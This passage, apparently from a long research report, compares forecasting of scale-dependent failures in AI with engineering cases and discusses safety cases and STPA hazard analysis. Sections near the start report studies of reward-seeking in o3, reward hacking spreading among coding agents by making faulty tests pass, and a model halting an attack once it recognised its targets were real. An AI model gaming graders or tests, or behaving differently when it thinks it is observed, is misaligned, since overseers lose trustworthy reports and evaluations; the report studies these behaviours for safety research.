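| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Reversing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. Both versions could break a promise, so the large difference is in propensity. Ability may still have contributed, since a model must have some internal representation of its grader before it can act on what the grader rewards.

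The increase appeared with longer training, not with a larger model. All the evidence for it comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and it was small or uncertain on two of the four main tests. Four saved versions are also too few to show whether there is a threshold. Højmark and colleagues found some independent support in two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. That training raised the grader's influence from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

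In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for the same effect in the open model Olmo 3 by comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a project for a training course, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents needed more work. The increase may be particular to o3's training, or Olmo's training may have been too different to produce it.

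### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A trend measured in one training run cannot be extended to other kinds of training without some account of what causes it. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that carried out the o3 study with OpenAI, has made understanding such causes its priority. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives as the reason that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

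One approach borrows the Price equation from evolutionary theory. Let z be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the weight that training gives the answer, with an average of w̄. Then

change in the trait's share = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + T

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when answers with the trait tend to receive more reward, and T accounts for changes in the trait itself as training alters the model. Suppose that half of a model's answers have the trait, and that the grader accepts 60 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the others. The covariance is 0.05 and the average weight is 0.5, so if T is zero, the trait's share rises by 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent. This can happen even if the trait did not contribute to the reward, as long as it is more common in the rewarded answers than in the others.

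*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation by tracking three features of a model's internal activity as the model learned to solve school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward predicted whether the feature would strengthen or weaken, but not how much or how steadily it would change.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces the framework. *Physics of RL* makes a prediction about one such pressure, proposing that more varied reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to reason about reward instead of earning it without thinking about it.

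A simple count shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model makes a million attempts in training, divided equally among n kinds of task. In one attempt in ten it uses a trick that works only on that kind of task, and in one in a thousand it uses a general strategy, working out what the grader rewards, which succeeds on every kind. Each trick then gets 100,000 ÷ n rounds of practice, and the general strategy gets 1,000 in total. With ten kinds of task, each trick gets ten times as much practice as the general strategy. With more than 100 kinds, the general strategy gets more practice than any single trick. If the model initially used the general strategy a tenth as often, the changeover would come at 1,000 kinds. These changeover points lie on a straight line when the number of kinds is plotted against the general strategy's initial frequency on logarithmic scales. *Physics of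 RL* reports a nearly straight boundary of this kind in a more detailed toy model.

The count assumes that practice on one kind of task carries over fully to all the others, which may not be true of real models. A more basic problem is that "Do what the user wants" also works across many environments, so variety alone is no reason to expect reward-seeking rather than ordinary helpfulness. The two earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes. The prediction is therefore more convincing for training with many flawed graders than for varied training in general.

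Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, with accurate graders for some copies and flawed ones for others. The experiment would scale the variety of training while keeping model size and compute fixed. Researchers would then measure the grader's influence with contrasting documents, as in the o3 study. If that influence did not rise with variety, the prediction would be wrong, at least for that model. Each condition would need several random seeds, since Zhao and colleagues found that identical small models can end up with different skills.

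### Cheating that spreads between agents

The number of agents working together is another kind of scale, and the one most like the number of generators in a grid. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass a test, and to stop and report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

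Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over several rounds and could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent.

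The comparison between 44 and 2 per cent does not prove copying by itself, because only the planted cheater's neighbours were assigned to be next to a cheater. Experiments that changed only what an agent saw give stronger evidence. Adding one example of cheating, marked as accepted, to a record of teammates' work raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent in the model used for the networks, and from 9 to 86 per cent in the older GPT-4.1. Marking the same example as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it.

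Size alone did almost nothing. When agents had no earlier work to look at, none of 155 cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. But size can still matter indirectly. If each agent has a small chance p of cheating without any example, the chance that at least one of n agents does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one cheat is about 7 per cent for a team of 7 and 92 per cent for a team of 256. Whether cheating then spreads depends on how the agents are connected. If six others see each cheat, and each copies it with a probability above one in six, every cheat leads on average to more than one new cheat, so cheating spreads, at least until agents begin to share the same neighbours. Cheating would therefore usually start and spread in a large team but would usually not appear in a small one.

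Cheating would then be a scale-dependent failure mechanism in the full sense. Testing one member alone would not reveal it, but someone who had measured p and the rate of copying in small groups could estimate when it would appear. The same is true of inter-area oscillation in joined power grids. Vaid did not test this estimate, because all the networks were the same size and began with a planted cheat.

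The mechanism also depends heavily on the model and the task. When Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. None of the 3,055 submissions on a second problem in the network experiment broke the rule. All the tasks were programming problems with one wrong test, so the rates may differ greatly on other kinds of tasks.

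## The arguments over whether AI is less predictable or only less studied

Engineers forecast how Turkey's power grid would swing against the rest of Europe's before they connected the two. Nobody can predict with similar confidence what the next large language model will be able to do. One explanation is that AI is inherently harder to predict. Another is that engineers have had decades or centuries to study grids and bridges, while large language models date only from the late 2010s. Research should gradually close the gap if the cause is a lack of study, but if the cause is AI itself, developers will have to plan for surprises however much they learn.

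### The case for a difference in kind

The argument that AI is less predictable by nature has four premises:

1. Engineers know the laws that govern a bridge or a reactor before they build it, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after training it.
2. Dimensionless numbers let a small test stand for a large system, and AI has no such numbers.
3. A plant does harm by releasing energy or material, and a team can list the ways this could happen. Nobody can list everything a model might learn to do.
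4. New models arrive faster than researchers can study the surprises in the old ones.

Some AI safety researchers reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They group neural networks with ecosystems, economies and road traffic as complex systems, in which many parts interact and nobody can trace the behaviour of the whole to any one part. Feedback makes such systems hard to control. For example, a city that widens a road to relieve congestion may attract enough new drivers to fill it. The usual engineering remedies of reliable parts, separate modules and spare capacity do little about this because no single part is at fault. These researchers also distrust extrapolation. If abrupt changes have become more common as AI systems have grown, anyone who extrapolates should expect past trends to break. But the evidence for this increase is thin, because people who list notable surprises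 remember the recent ones best.

*Complex Systems for AI Safety*, a textbook chapter, says that new properties can "switch on" as a system grows, so a system that is safe when small may not be safe when large. But it also says that cautiously enlarging a system that works is more likely to succeed than building a large one from scratch.

### Gall's maxim

Gall (1975) gives a well-known version of this idea in *Systemantics*, a partly comic book which maintains that a large system made by enlarging a small one "does not behave like the smaller system". The Library of Congress catalogued it under "anecdotes, facetiae, satire", and it is mostly about governments, universities and other human organisations, though Gall thought the same laws applied to a steamship. He says that the enormous shed built at Cape Kennedy to protect rockets from the weather produces its own clouds and rain. He also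 describes the pyramid of the Egyptian king Snofru. Its builders tried to give a gigantic stepped tower smooth, sloping sides. According to a physicist Gall cites, a stepped tower of that size is stable but a smooth pyramid is not, and Snofru's fell down.

The maxim is a reasonable warning, but it can't be used to predict what will change or at what size. It applies equally to Galileo's beam, whose limit anyone can calculate, and to a complete surprise. It is also false if taken literally, because Froude's model hulls made the same pattern of waves as full-sized ships when he towed them at the right speed.

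One of Gall's own examples suggests that a larger system can be predictable. He reports that engineers found the chance of a malfunction in early computers to be proportional to the fourth power of the number of vacuum tubes. If each tube had a small, independent chance of failing, doubling the number of tubes would roughly double the chance of a malfunction. Under a fourth-power law, it would rise sixteenfold. If Gall's figure is right, the chance of a malfunction grew much faster than independent failures would explain, but engineers could still use the rule to estimate it for the next machine.

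The argument from complex systems has a similar weakness. It is circular if "complex" just means "hard to predict". If it means "having many interacting parts and feedback", a power grid is complex too, yet engineers predicted the frequency of the Turkish swing. Krakauer and colleagues point out that emergence, as physicists use the word, makes prediction easier. Engineers can build a bridge without using quantum mechanics, and economists can forecast recessions, if imperfectly, from prices, unemployment and interest rates without tracking each person. Calling a neural network complex therefore leaves open whether researchers can find a few quantities that predict its behaviour.

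Feedback is a more serious problem when a system reacts to the test itself. A ship's hull behaves the same way in a towing tank whether or not anyone is measuring it. But in Anthropic's security tests, one model stopped its attack after recognising that its targets were real, so a test that a model takes for a simulation may not show what it would do when it believes the situation is real. This problem also occurs outside AI. People walking on the Millennium Bridge reacted to its movement, and engineers could predict the sway once they had measured that reaction.

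### What the governing laws do and do not provide

People who say engineers know the laws in advance are confusing a basic law with its consequences. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed more than 250 years after Newton published his laws of motion, but nobody had worked out what those laws implied for such a slender deck. Planners of the western American grid had known about inter-area oscillation for three decades before the 1996 outage, but their model had the wrong damping.

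Theory sometimes comes after construction. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it. Inventors developed aeroplanes partly by trial and error, and their aeroplanes likewise came before the theory of flight and helped to motivate it.

AI developers, meanwhile, know the basic law of training exactly, because they wrote it. In its simplest form, each step follows the rule

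new parameters = old parameters − η × slope of the loss

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Developers can also record every parameter at every step. Simon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. In this respect a neural network is easier to study than a footbridge, whose damping designers rarely know before it is built.

What AI mostly lacks is the layer of theory between the basic law and the finished product. Bridge engineers have separate formulas for buckling, flutter and swaying under crowds. AI researchers have a few formulas of this kind for training. Suppose that near its lowest point the loss rises as sx²/2, where x is the distance from that point and s is the sharpness of the curve. The slope is then sx, so one step of training changes x to

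x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

The product ηs is a dimensionless number with a threshold at 2. Below the threshold, x gets smaller with each step, while above it, each step overshoots the lowest point and ends farther from it than it began.

In experiments with real networks that use the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness typically rises until ηs is about 2 and then stays close to that value. Someone who knew only the simple formula would have predicted this threshold, but would also have expected training to break down there. Training continues because the real loss is not a perfect parabola and the oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions.

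No comparable formula connects training to particular abilities. Simon and colleagues report that even for loss, nobody can reliably derive a scaling law's exponents from the data and the network's design in realistic settings. Engineers' advantage here is theory that people worked out over many years, often after something had failed. AI researchers might develop similar theory, although nobody has shown that simple laws for abilities exist.

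### Matching a small model to a large one

Flow through a pipe shows what a dimensionless number can do. *Similarity Learning with neural networks* (2024) explains that friction in a smooth pipe depends only on the Reynolds number:

Reynolds number = ρUD ÷ μ

Here ρ is the fluid's density, U its average speed, D the pipe's diameter and μ the fluid's viscosity. Water flowing at 1 metre per second through a 10-centimetre pipe has a Reynolds number of about 100,000, and so does water flowing at 2 metres per second through a 5-centimetre pipe. An engineer can therefore test the narrow pipe to learn about the wide one, but only after accounting for every quantity that matters. If the walls are rough, for example, the size of the bumps relative to the diameter has to match too.

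*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) compares how loss falls during training in models of different sizes, each trained with the best division of compute between parameters and data. When the researchers rescaled each curve so that its final compute and final loss both equalled 1, the curves coincided. If the learning rate decreased during training, the rescaled curves for different sizes differed less than those from repeated runs with different random seeds.

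*Scaling with Collapse* (2025) extends the result to larger language models and shows that the models need the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter, and the same setting for how much of the recent training the optimiser in effect averages over. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens corresponds to one with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, although the smaller model uses a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer can compare the large run with the expected curve during training and use the curve to estimate the final loss.

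AI therefore does have something like a dimensionless number, but these matches apply to loss. A small hull run at a lower speed can reproduce a ship's wave pattern, but no choice of settings makes the small model write programs as well as the large one.

How developers enlarge a network also matters. Simon and colleagues describe two ways to widen one, which differ in how strongly developers scale down the final layer. Dividing by the square root of the width leaves a very wide network's internal representations almost unchanged during training, while dividing by the width itself lets them change a great deal, and the network can learn new features. Galileo's bone example involves a similar choice, since an animal three times as long needs bones of different proportions.

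Larger networks can also be simpler to work with, though Gall's maxim might suggest otherwise. Very wide networks are often easier to analyse than narrow ones, just as a simple law describes a gas of many molecules but not a handful of them. In Lourie and colleagues' small-scale experiments, the number of training settings that effectively mattered fell towards one as models grew.

### Listing dangers and finding time to study them

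The claim that engineers can list dangers while AI developers cannot is partly right. A chemist who knows what is in a reactor can in principle calculate an upper limit on the heat it could release, even without knowing which reactions will occur. No conserved quantity limits what a model can learn in the same way. But calculating the limit on heat does not identify the dangerous reactions. T2's owners knew that their reactor contained sodium and diglyme, but did not foresee that the two would react violently.

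The speed of new releases differs from the other premises because it concerns how much time researchers have. Suppose that new models bring 12 surprises a year and researchers can explain 8. After five years, 20 surprises remain unexplained. If the number of researchers then doubles and they explain 16 a year, they clear the backlog in another five years. The same calculation would apply to bridges. If more time or more researchers would solve the problem, the speed of releases supports the view that AI is only less studied.

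Emergent abilities show how long the lag can be. In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to sudden jumps in test scores, and the method of forecasting them with hints appeared in November 2026. By then, developers had long since replaced the models in which the jumps first appeared. The Millennium Bridge, by contrast, stayed closed while engineers measured and corrected its sway.

A stronger version of the premise is that knowledge about one model may not apply to the next. The buckling formula applies to new steel struts as well as old ones, but the loss at which Du and colleagues' models began to pass certain tests does not carry over to another developer's models. If each new generation makes much of what was known useless, researchers could work for decades and accumulate little knowledge. The evidence is mixed, since the relation between loss on ordinary text and loss on test answers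 stays much the same when the architecture changes but not when the training data change. If the pace of releases never slows, AI could also remain less studied indefinitely. People deciding whether to release a model would then face the same uncertainty as if AI were unpredictable by nature.

### The case that AI has only been studied less

The rival argument, that AI is only less studied, draws on the history of engineering, where surprises became predictable once somebody identified the mechanism behind them. The American grid link of 1964 surprised its planners, but by 2010 engineers could forecast the Turkish swing. According to this argument, AI forecasts are improving in the same way, and no known barrier would stop them from improving further.

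The best evidence that forecasts are improving is that some earlier ones failed because of poor methods. The two most influential studies of scaling laws, published in 2020 and 2022, disagreed about how developers should use additional compute. The first found that they should increase parameters much faster than data, and the second that they should increase both at the same rate. As a result, developers trained early language models on too little text. Lourie and colleagues report that later researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters, how slowly to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to tune the settings separately for each model size.

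Other researchers had concluded that scaling laws based on models with fewer than 100 million parameters were unreliable. But Lourie and colleagues derived an accurate law from well-tuned models far smaller than that, the smallest of which trained in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Reducing the learning rate during training lowered the squared error of their predictions for a larger model by 98 per cent.

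Forecasts of test scores may improve in the same way. Lourie and colleagues found only 39 per cent of tasks predictable in 2025, but they limited that conclusion to "current practice" and suggested that better measurement and fitting might overcome the difficulties. A year later, van Adrichem and colleagues used partial solutions as hints when forecasting the performance of the largest model in a series, and these forecasts beat ordinary ones in 17 of 19 comparisons. Researchers have also begun to identify the mechanisms behind abrupt gains. Baherwani and colleagues traced one such gain to particular attention heads, much as engineers traced unstable swings to voltage regulators.

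Simon and colleagues add that scientists often measure a regularity long before they can explain it, as with Boyle's law for gases and Ohm's law for electric circuits. Today's scaling laws could be at that stage. But Simon and colleagues caution that most aggregate measurements of neural networks do not seem to follow any simple law, so the success in predicting loss may not extend to abilities. Nobody has found a barrier to better forecasts, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the field is young and few people have looked for one.

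### Hindsight and luck

The history of engineering looks more encouraging in hindsight than it should, because textbooks tend to cover surprises that somebody has explained. The record also includes the three tanker explosions of 1969, which still have no definite cause. Explaining one mechanism did not prevent the next surprise, either. Engineers who knew about inter-area swings still had to deal with twisting turbine shafts in 1970, damaged wind turbines in 2009 and the Iberian blackout in 2025. Study made each effect easier to predict after somebody had named it, but a few famous failures cannot show whether it also made new effects rarer. That would require counting surprises by decade and comparing the counts with the number and size of the systems built.

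The successful AI forecasts so far were also made in hindsight, for models that already existed. They cover only abilities that somebody has written a test for. Engineering calculations have a similar limitation, but there are probably far more AI abilities without a test than failure mechanisms without a calculation.

Luck in training may set a lower limit on forecasting errors. Zhao and colleagues found that small models differing only in their random seeds could differ in whether they learned a skill. Suppose a model has probability p of learning a skill, and scores 90 per cent on a test if it does and zero if it does not. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 90p, and its typical (root-mean-square) error is 90 × √(p(1 − p)).

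| Chance of learning the skill | Best forecast of the score | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9 |
| 10% | 9% | 27 |
| 50% | 45% | 45 |
| 90% | 81% | 27 |
| 99% | 89% | 9 |

A forecaster who knows only the model's size, data and settings cannot do better than this. A computer can in principle repeat a run exactly with the same seed, so the result is not truly random. But nobody knows a general way to predict a given seed's result that takes less computation than training the model.

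The table also shows that the limit is severe only when success and failure are both likely. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, larger models succeeded more consistently, so luck should matter less in models well above the size at which a skill first appears. Luck also matters less for the total number of skills learned. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of learning each of 1,000 independent skills, it will learn between about 469 and 531 of them 95 per cent of the time, though nobody can predict which ones. This may partly explain why overall loss is so much easier to forecast than a single ability.

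Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the chance that a run succeeds separately from the score of successful runs. In their addition experiments, both changed gradually with model size, apart from a jump at three layers. Extra width did not help models with only one layer.

Engineers deal with variation between supposedly identical parts by testing many samples and designing for the weak ones. An AI developer could do the same with small models but could not afford to train a hundred copies of a very large one. Variation between random seeds is therefore good evidence that some individual abilities will stay hard to forecast near their thresholds, but much weaker evidence that large models are unpredictable in general.

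### Sealed cells and hinted tests

The sealed cells used in the T2 investigation retained the heat that the laboratory flask had lost. Similarly, hints supply steps that a small AI model would otherwise get wrong. Both methods reveal behavior that is otherwise hidden at small scale.

The two methods differ in how they get from the small result to the large one. In a cell that loses no heat to its surroundings, the reaction warms both the liquid and the cell. If it releases heat Q, and C is the heat needed to warm something by one degree, the temperature rises by

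Q ÷ (C of the liquid + C of the cell)

In a full-sized reactor, the walls take up a much smaller share of the heat, so the rise is close to Q divided by the C of the liquid alone. The engineer therefore multiplies the measured rise by

1 + (C of the cell ÷ C of the liquid)

If the cell needs a fifth as much heat per degree as the liquid, a rise of 100 degrees in the test means about 120 degrees in the plant. This correction follows from conservation of energy and works for a recipe nobody has made before, as long as the same reactions take place. The exchange rate between hints and compute has no such basis, so researchers have to fit it to measurements, and it varies with the model family, the test and the kind of hint.

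Hints also give a small model something that the large model will not have. The sealed cells contained the same chemicals as the reactor, but a small model given half a solution may not solve the problem the way a large model would alone. Some models are too weak to benefit much from hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12 per cent on school mathematics even after seeing the whole worked solution, reworded to leave out the answer.

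The opposite problem can occur when a stronger teacher model influences each token. At moderate to high levels of help, scores improved when the researchers left out the small model's own preferences, which means much of the score came from the teacher. When the teacher was instead a model from the same family that had been shown the solution, it wrote unnatural answers that referred to the hint, and the forecasts were poor.

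The parallel fails most clearly for effects that nobody has identified beforehand. Investigators using a sealed cell do not need to know which reaction to look for, because any dangerous one will raise the temperature or pressure, which is also what bursts the vessel. A hinted test, by contrast, detects only the ability it was written for. AI's closest equivalent to a thermometer is loss, which falls whenever a model gets better at predicting text, but a fall in loss does not show which ability has improved or whether that ability is dangerous.

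Hinting could still be useful for known dangers. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest giving an agent part of a successful run and letting it finish the task, which would extend the method to long tasks. They think the method might also be useful in safety tests but have not tried it there. Cheaper tests would help, since the researchers estimate that one attempt by a leading model at one of the AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks costs $3,000 to $5,000.

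### Three kinds of prediction compared

The table grades how well people in each field, using the best methods available, can predict when a named effect will begin and how strong it will be, and how well they can foresee effects nobody has named. The grades are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Field | Onset of a named effect | Strength of a named effect | An effect nobody has named |
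|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Good, if engineers know the forces and the damping | Good for ordinary loads, worse once a deck becomes unstable | Poor |
| Chemical reactors | Good with sealed-cell tests | Good with sealed-cell tests | Fair, because heating a sample can reveal an unlisted reaction |
| Power grids | Fair, because it depends on small differences in damping | Good for the frequency of a swing, fair for its growth | Poor |
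| Loss of language models | No onset to predict, because loss falls smoothly | Good near the data, if researchers tune the small models well | Loss does not identify new abilities |
| Abilities of language models | Poor from plain test scores, fair with hints | Fair with hints, on tests that already exist | Poor |

A third position is that AI is only less studied for some kinds of prediction and may be less predictable for others. Scaling laws suggest that study explains much of the difference in predicting strength, since better tuning revealed an accurate law where none had been visible. The evidence on predicting the onset of an ability is mixed. Hints have quickly reduced prediction errors, but variation between seeds may keep those errors large near a threshold.

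More study may not be enough to predict effects that nobody has identified yet. Bridge and grid engineers have studied their systems for much longer than AI researchers have, and new effects still surprise them. Reactor engineers do better because they have a general way of detecting trouble, not because their field is older. This suggests that AI researchers should look for a measurement that responds to any dangerous ability, as temperature responds to any dangerous reaction, though nobody knows whether one exists.

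The third position fits the evidence better than either simpler argument, but it is less reassuring than it may sound, because someone deciding whether to release a model needs all three kinds of prediction. An accurate forecast of loss does not make up for missing a dangerous ability. The three also depend on one another, because nobody can forecast the onset or strength of an ability before naming it.

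Developers could test whether AI is less predictable or only less studied by publishing forecasts before each large training run. They would predict the loss and the scores on a fixed set of tests, and later record any important abilities the tests missed. If errors in the predicted scores kept shrinking from one generation of models to the next, lack of study would be the better explanation for them, but if the errors levelled off at about the size of the score differences caused by changing the random seed, luck in training would be. The record of missed abilities would show whether people were also getting better at foreseeing what to test.

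## Whether a list of hazards can be called complete after a system is scaled up

Before a larger system goes into service, someone has to decide that the search for hazards has gone far enough. People who call their list of hazards complete may mean that they have found every hazard, only that they have applied a stated search method to the whole system, or that any hazard they missed will come to light before it does serious harm. An outsider can check the second claim. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

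Nobody can tell from a list of hazards whether it is complete, because a missing hazard leaves no gap. Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many hazards are missing, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards in a plant, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the hazards in the plant, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing.

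Estimating the number of missed hazards from the overlap between two teams' lists assumes that one team's chance of finding a hazard doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. But both teams will probably miss a hazard that never mattered in smaller plants. The estimate leaves out such hazards because they don't affect the overlap, and they are the ones that matter most after scaling up.

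Engineers who build beyond past experience can therefore seldom show that they have found every hazard. They can more easily show that they searched properly, but that may not be enough, as Tacoma Narrows collapsed even though it met the accepted practice of its day. T2 could not have claimed to have searched properly, since investigators found no sign of a hazard study. Engineers also need reasons to think that any hazard they missed will appear early and do little damage, and several of their practices are meant to make that more likely.

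### How engineers go beyond past experience

Chemical companies often build a pilot plant, which runs a process at a size between laboratory and production. The hypothetical reaction that settled 0.8 degrees above its coolant in a one-litre vessel shows why. The table covers the same reaction in vessels of the same shape, each with twice the volume of the one before.

| Volume | Liquid settles above coolant by | Runs away if pushed above coolant by |
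|---|---|---|
| 64 litres | 3.7°C | 37°C |
| 128 litres | 5.2°C | 31°C |
| 256 litres | 7.9°C | 24°C |
| 512 litres | never settles | always runs away |

A company that went straight from 64 to 512 litres would get no warning. If it stopped at 128 and 256 litres, it would see the settled temperature rise by 1.5 degrees and then by 2.7, and would have reason to measure the reaction before doubling again. The measurements would show that the limit is about 398 litres, so the next vessel could be at most 55 per cent larger than the 256-litre one.

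The safe size of a step depends on how near the threshold is, so limiting steps to a fixed percentage does not ensure safety. The Quebec Bridge, which collapsed, had a main span only about 6 per cent longer than the Forth Bridge's, and the order that led to Synthron's fatal accident was only 12 per cent larger than its usual batch.

Scaling up in small steps helps only if engineers measure something that changes before the failure, as damping did on the Millennium Bridge. At T2, normal batches would never have been hot enough to reveal the reaction between sodium and the solvent.

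Since the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, designers of long bridges have tested scale models of their decks in wind tunnels. The experimenter matches the ratio of wind speed to the product of the deck's width and twisting frequency. A one-fiftieth scale model of Tacoma's deck would be 24 centimetres wide. If it twisted twice a second, ten times as often as the real deck, a wind of 3.8 metres per second would correspond to the 19 metres per second that destroyed the bridge, provided that the model's shape, relative weight and damping also matched. The experimenter can then raise the wind speed to find the critical value. The model will swing even if the designer did not anticipate the cause, so the test can expose unexpected kinds of wind-driven motion, though not motion caused by crowds.

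In a proof test, engineers load the finished object beyond its working load before anyone depends on it. Makers of pressure vessels usually test with water because it stores so little energy under pressure that a split vessel will leak instead of exploding. Any unexpected failure therefore happens when it is harmless. But a proof test covers only the kind of load applied, as the dancers on the Solférino footbridge showed.

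A safety margin protects against an effect missing from the hazard list if the effect is small and acts like extra load. For example, if a beam that can carry 1.5 times its own weight is enlarged by 20 per cent in every dimension, the square-cube law reduces that factor to 1.25, and the beam still supports itself. But extra strength does little to prevent flutter.

Part 25 of the US federal aviation regulations, which sets airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes, treats strength and flutter separately. The structure must carry 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds without failing. The manufacturer must also show that, in normal conditions, the aeroplane will not flutter at speeds up to 15 per cent above its design dive speed. Because the force of the air grows with the square of the speed, this is a margin of about 32 per cent in force. For a new design,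 the manufacturer must also flight-test the full-sized aeroplane up to its highest demonstrated dive speed, and show that damping is adequate throughout and does not drop sharply as the aeroplane approaches that speed. This rule deals with a named hazard, flutter, but it requires engineers to monitor damping, which gives warning of it.

Once a system is running, engineers can monitor it and stop if something looks wrong. After Turkey joined the European grid, they measured the damping of the new power oscillation, and operators could have opened the three connecting lines if the damping had been too weak. Monitoring only helps if someone acts on the results. T2 kept making batches after a runaway reaction in its fifth full-size one, and at Quebec the plates bent for weeks before the bridge collapsed.

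An accident-free start also gives only limited evidence of safety. If every run has the same chance of disaster, n runs without one show with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance is below about 3 ÷ n. T2 made 133 batches at the larger size before one exploded. That record could not have ruled out a risk of one explosion in every 45 batches.

### What safety-case authors say about hazards that appear with scale

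Engineers in several industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). AI developers have begun to adopt them, and writers on the subject disagree about how much of the older practice can still apply when larger models gain unforeseen abilities.

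Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that classical safety cases depend on having analysed all the hazards. Engineers can do this because they design a system to a specification and can trace each function to a requirement and a component. Nobody specifies the abilities that a larger language model turns out to have, so an analyst working from the requirements will not find them and may miss the hazards they create. Lee and colleagues recommend a shift "from completeness to adaptability", in which a safety argument earns trust because it can be revised and retested as new behaviour is discovered.

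The point about specifications is sound, but the contrast with engineering is less sharp than it looks, because bridges have also been built to specifications that did not mention flutter or swaying crowds. Lee and colleagues accept that traditional safety cases already deal with uncertainty, but say that in AI it arises in different places and at different times.

Adaptability alone does not make a system safe. Bridge engineers adapted well to the failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, but only after it had fallen. An AI developer who plans to revise a safety case after each surprise also needs evidence that the surprise will be mild, that somebody will notice it, and that the developer can undo the step that caused it.

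Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. They agree that more advanced AI brings new kinds of hazardous event, and that it is unclear which ones a developer should list. They mainly object that in many AI safety cases, developers start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, they write, an aeroplane is fit to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence.

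Much of the safety work on hazards that appear with scale would move to the period before training. A developer would ask what a larger model might become able to do, which choices of data or method would reduce the danger, and what would justify stopping. The developer would record the answers in a hazard log and update it until the model is retired.

The approach is less helpful with a hazard that nobody suspects. Feakins and colleagues discuss residual risk, which remains after developers have done what they reasonably can, and which a named person must decide whether to accept. In their examples, this risk always comes from a hazard that somebody has identified, such as help with making weapons. An unsuspected hazard has no entry in the log, so nobody decides whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues mention emergence only briefly, as an idea from systems safety that may help people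 understand the new abilities of language models.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) focuses on how developers look for hazards. Mylius found that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method. He proposes systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which is common in aviation and other hazardous industries.

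Analysts using STPA first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including people, software and AI agents. For every control action in the diagram, they ask what would happen if it

- did not take place
- took place but was wrong or harmful
- came at the wrong time or in the wrong order
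- lasted too long or not long enough.

Finally, the team works out what could cause each dangerous case. A diagram with 25 control actions produces 100 questions, so the team can show that it has answered them all.

These questions can expose a hazard before anyone knows which ability will make it serious. One control action in Anthropic's security tests was to cut the test environment off from the internet. Asking what would happen if the environment stayed connected leads directly to the error behind the incidents, whatever the model's skills. The answer doesn't show how capable a model must be before the open connection matters, but a developer can close the connection without knowing that.

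The search for hazards is complete only for the diagram the analysts drew. If larger teams of agents begin to copy one another's cheating, a diagram of a single agent would omit that influence. Analysts would have to redraw the diagram whenever a new ability or a larger team created a new connection. Mylius recommends STPA partly because it covers interactions that analysts would miss by examining each part alone, though he applies it to the system around a model, not to the model's inner workings.

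He argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain of having missed no significant risk. His argument does not show that using such a method is enough. His best practical evidence comes from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Google judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Google made that judgement in hindsight, about software whose functions people had designed.

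### Perplexity as a limit on each step

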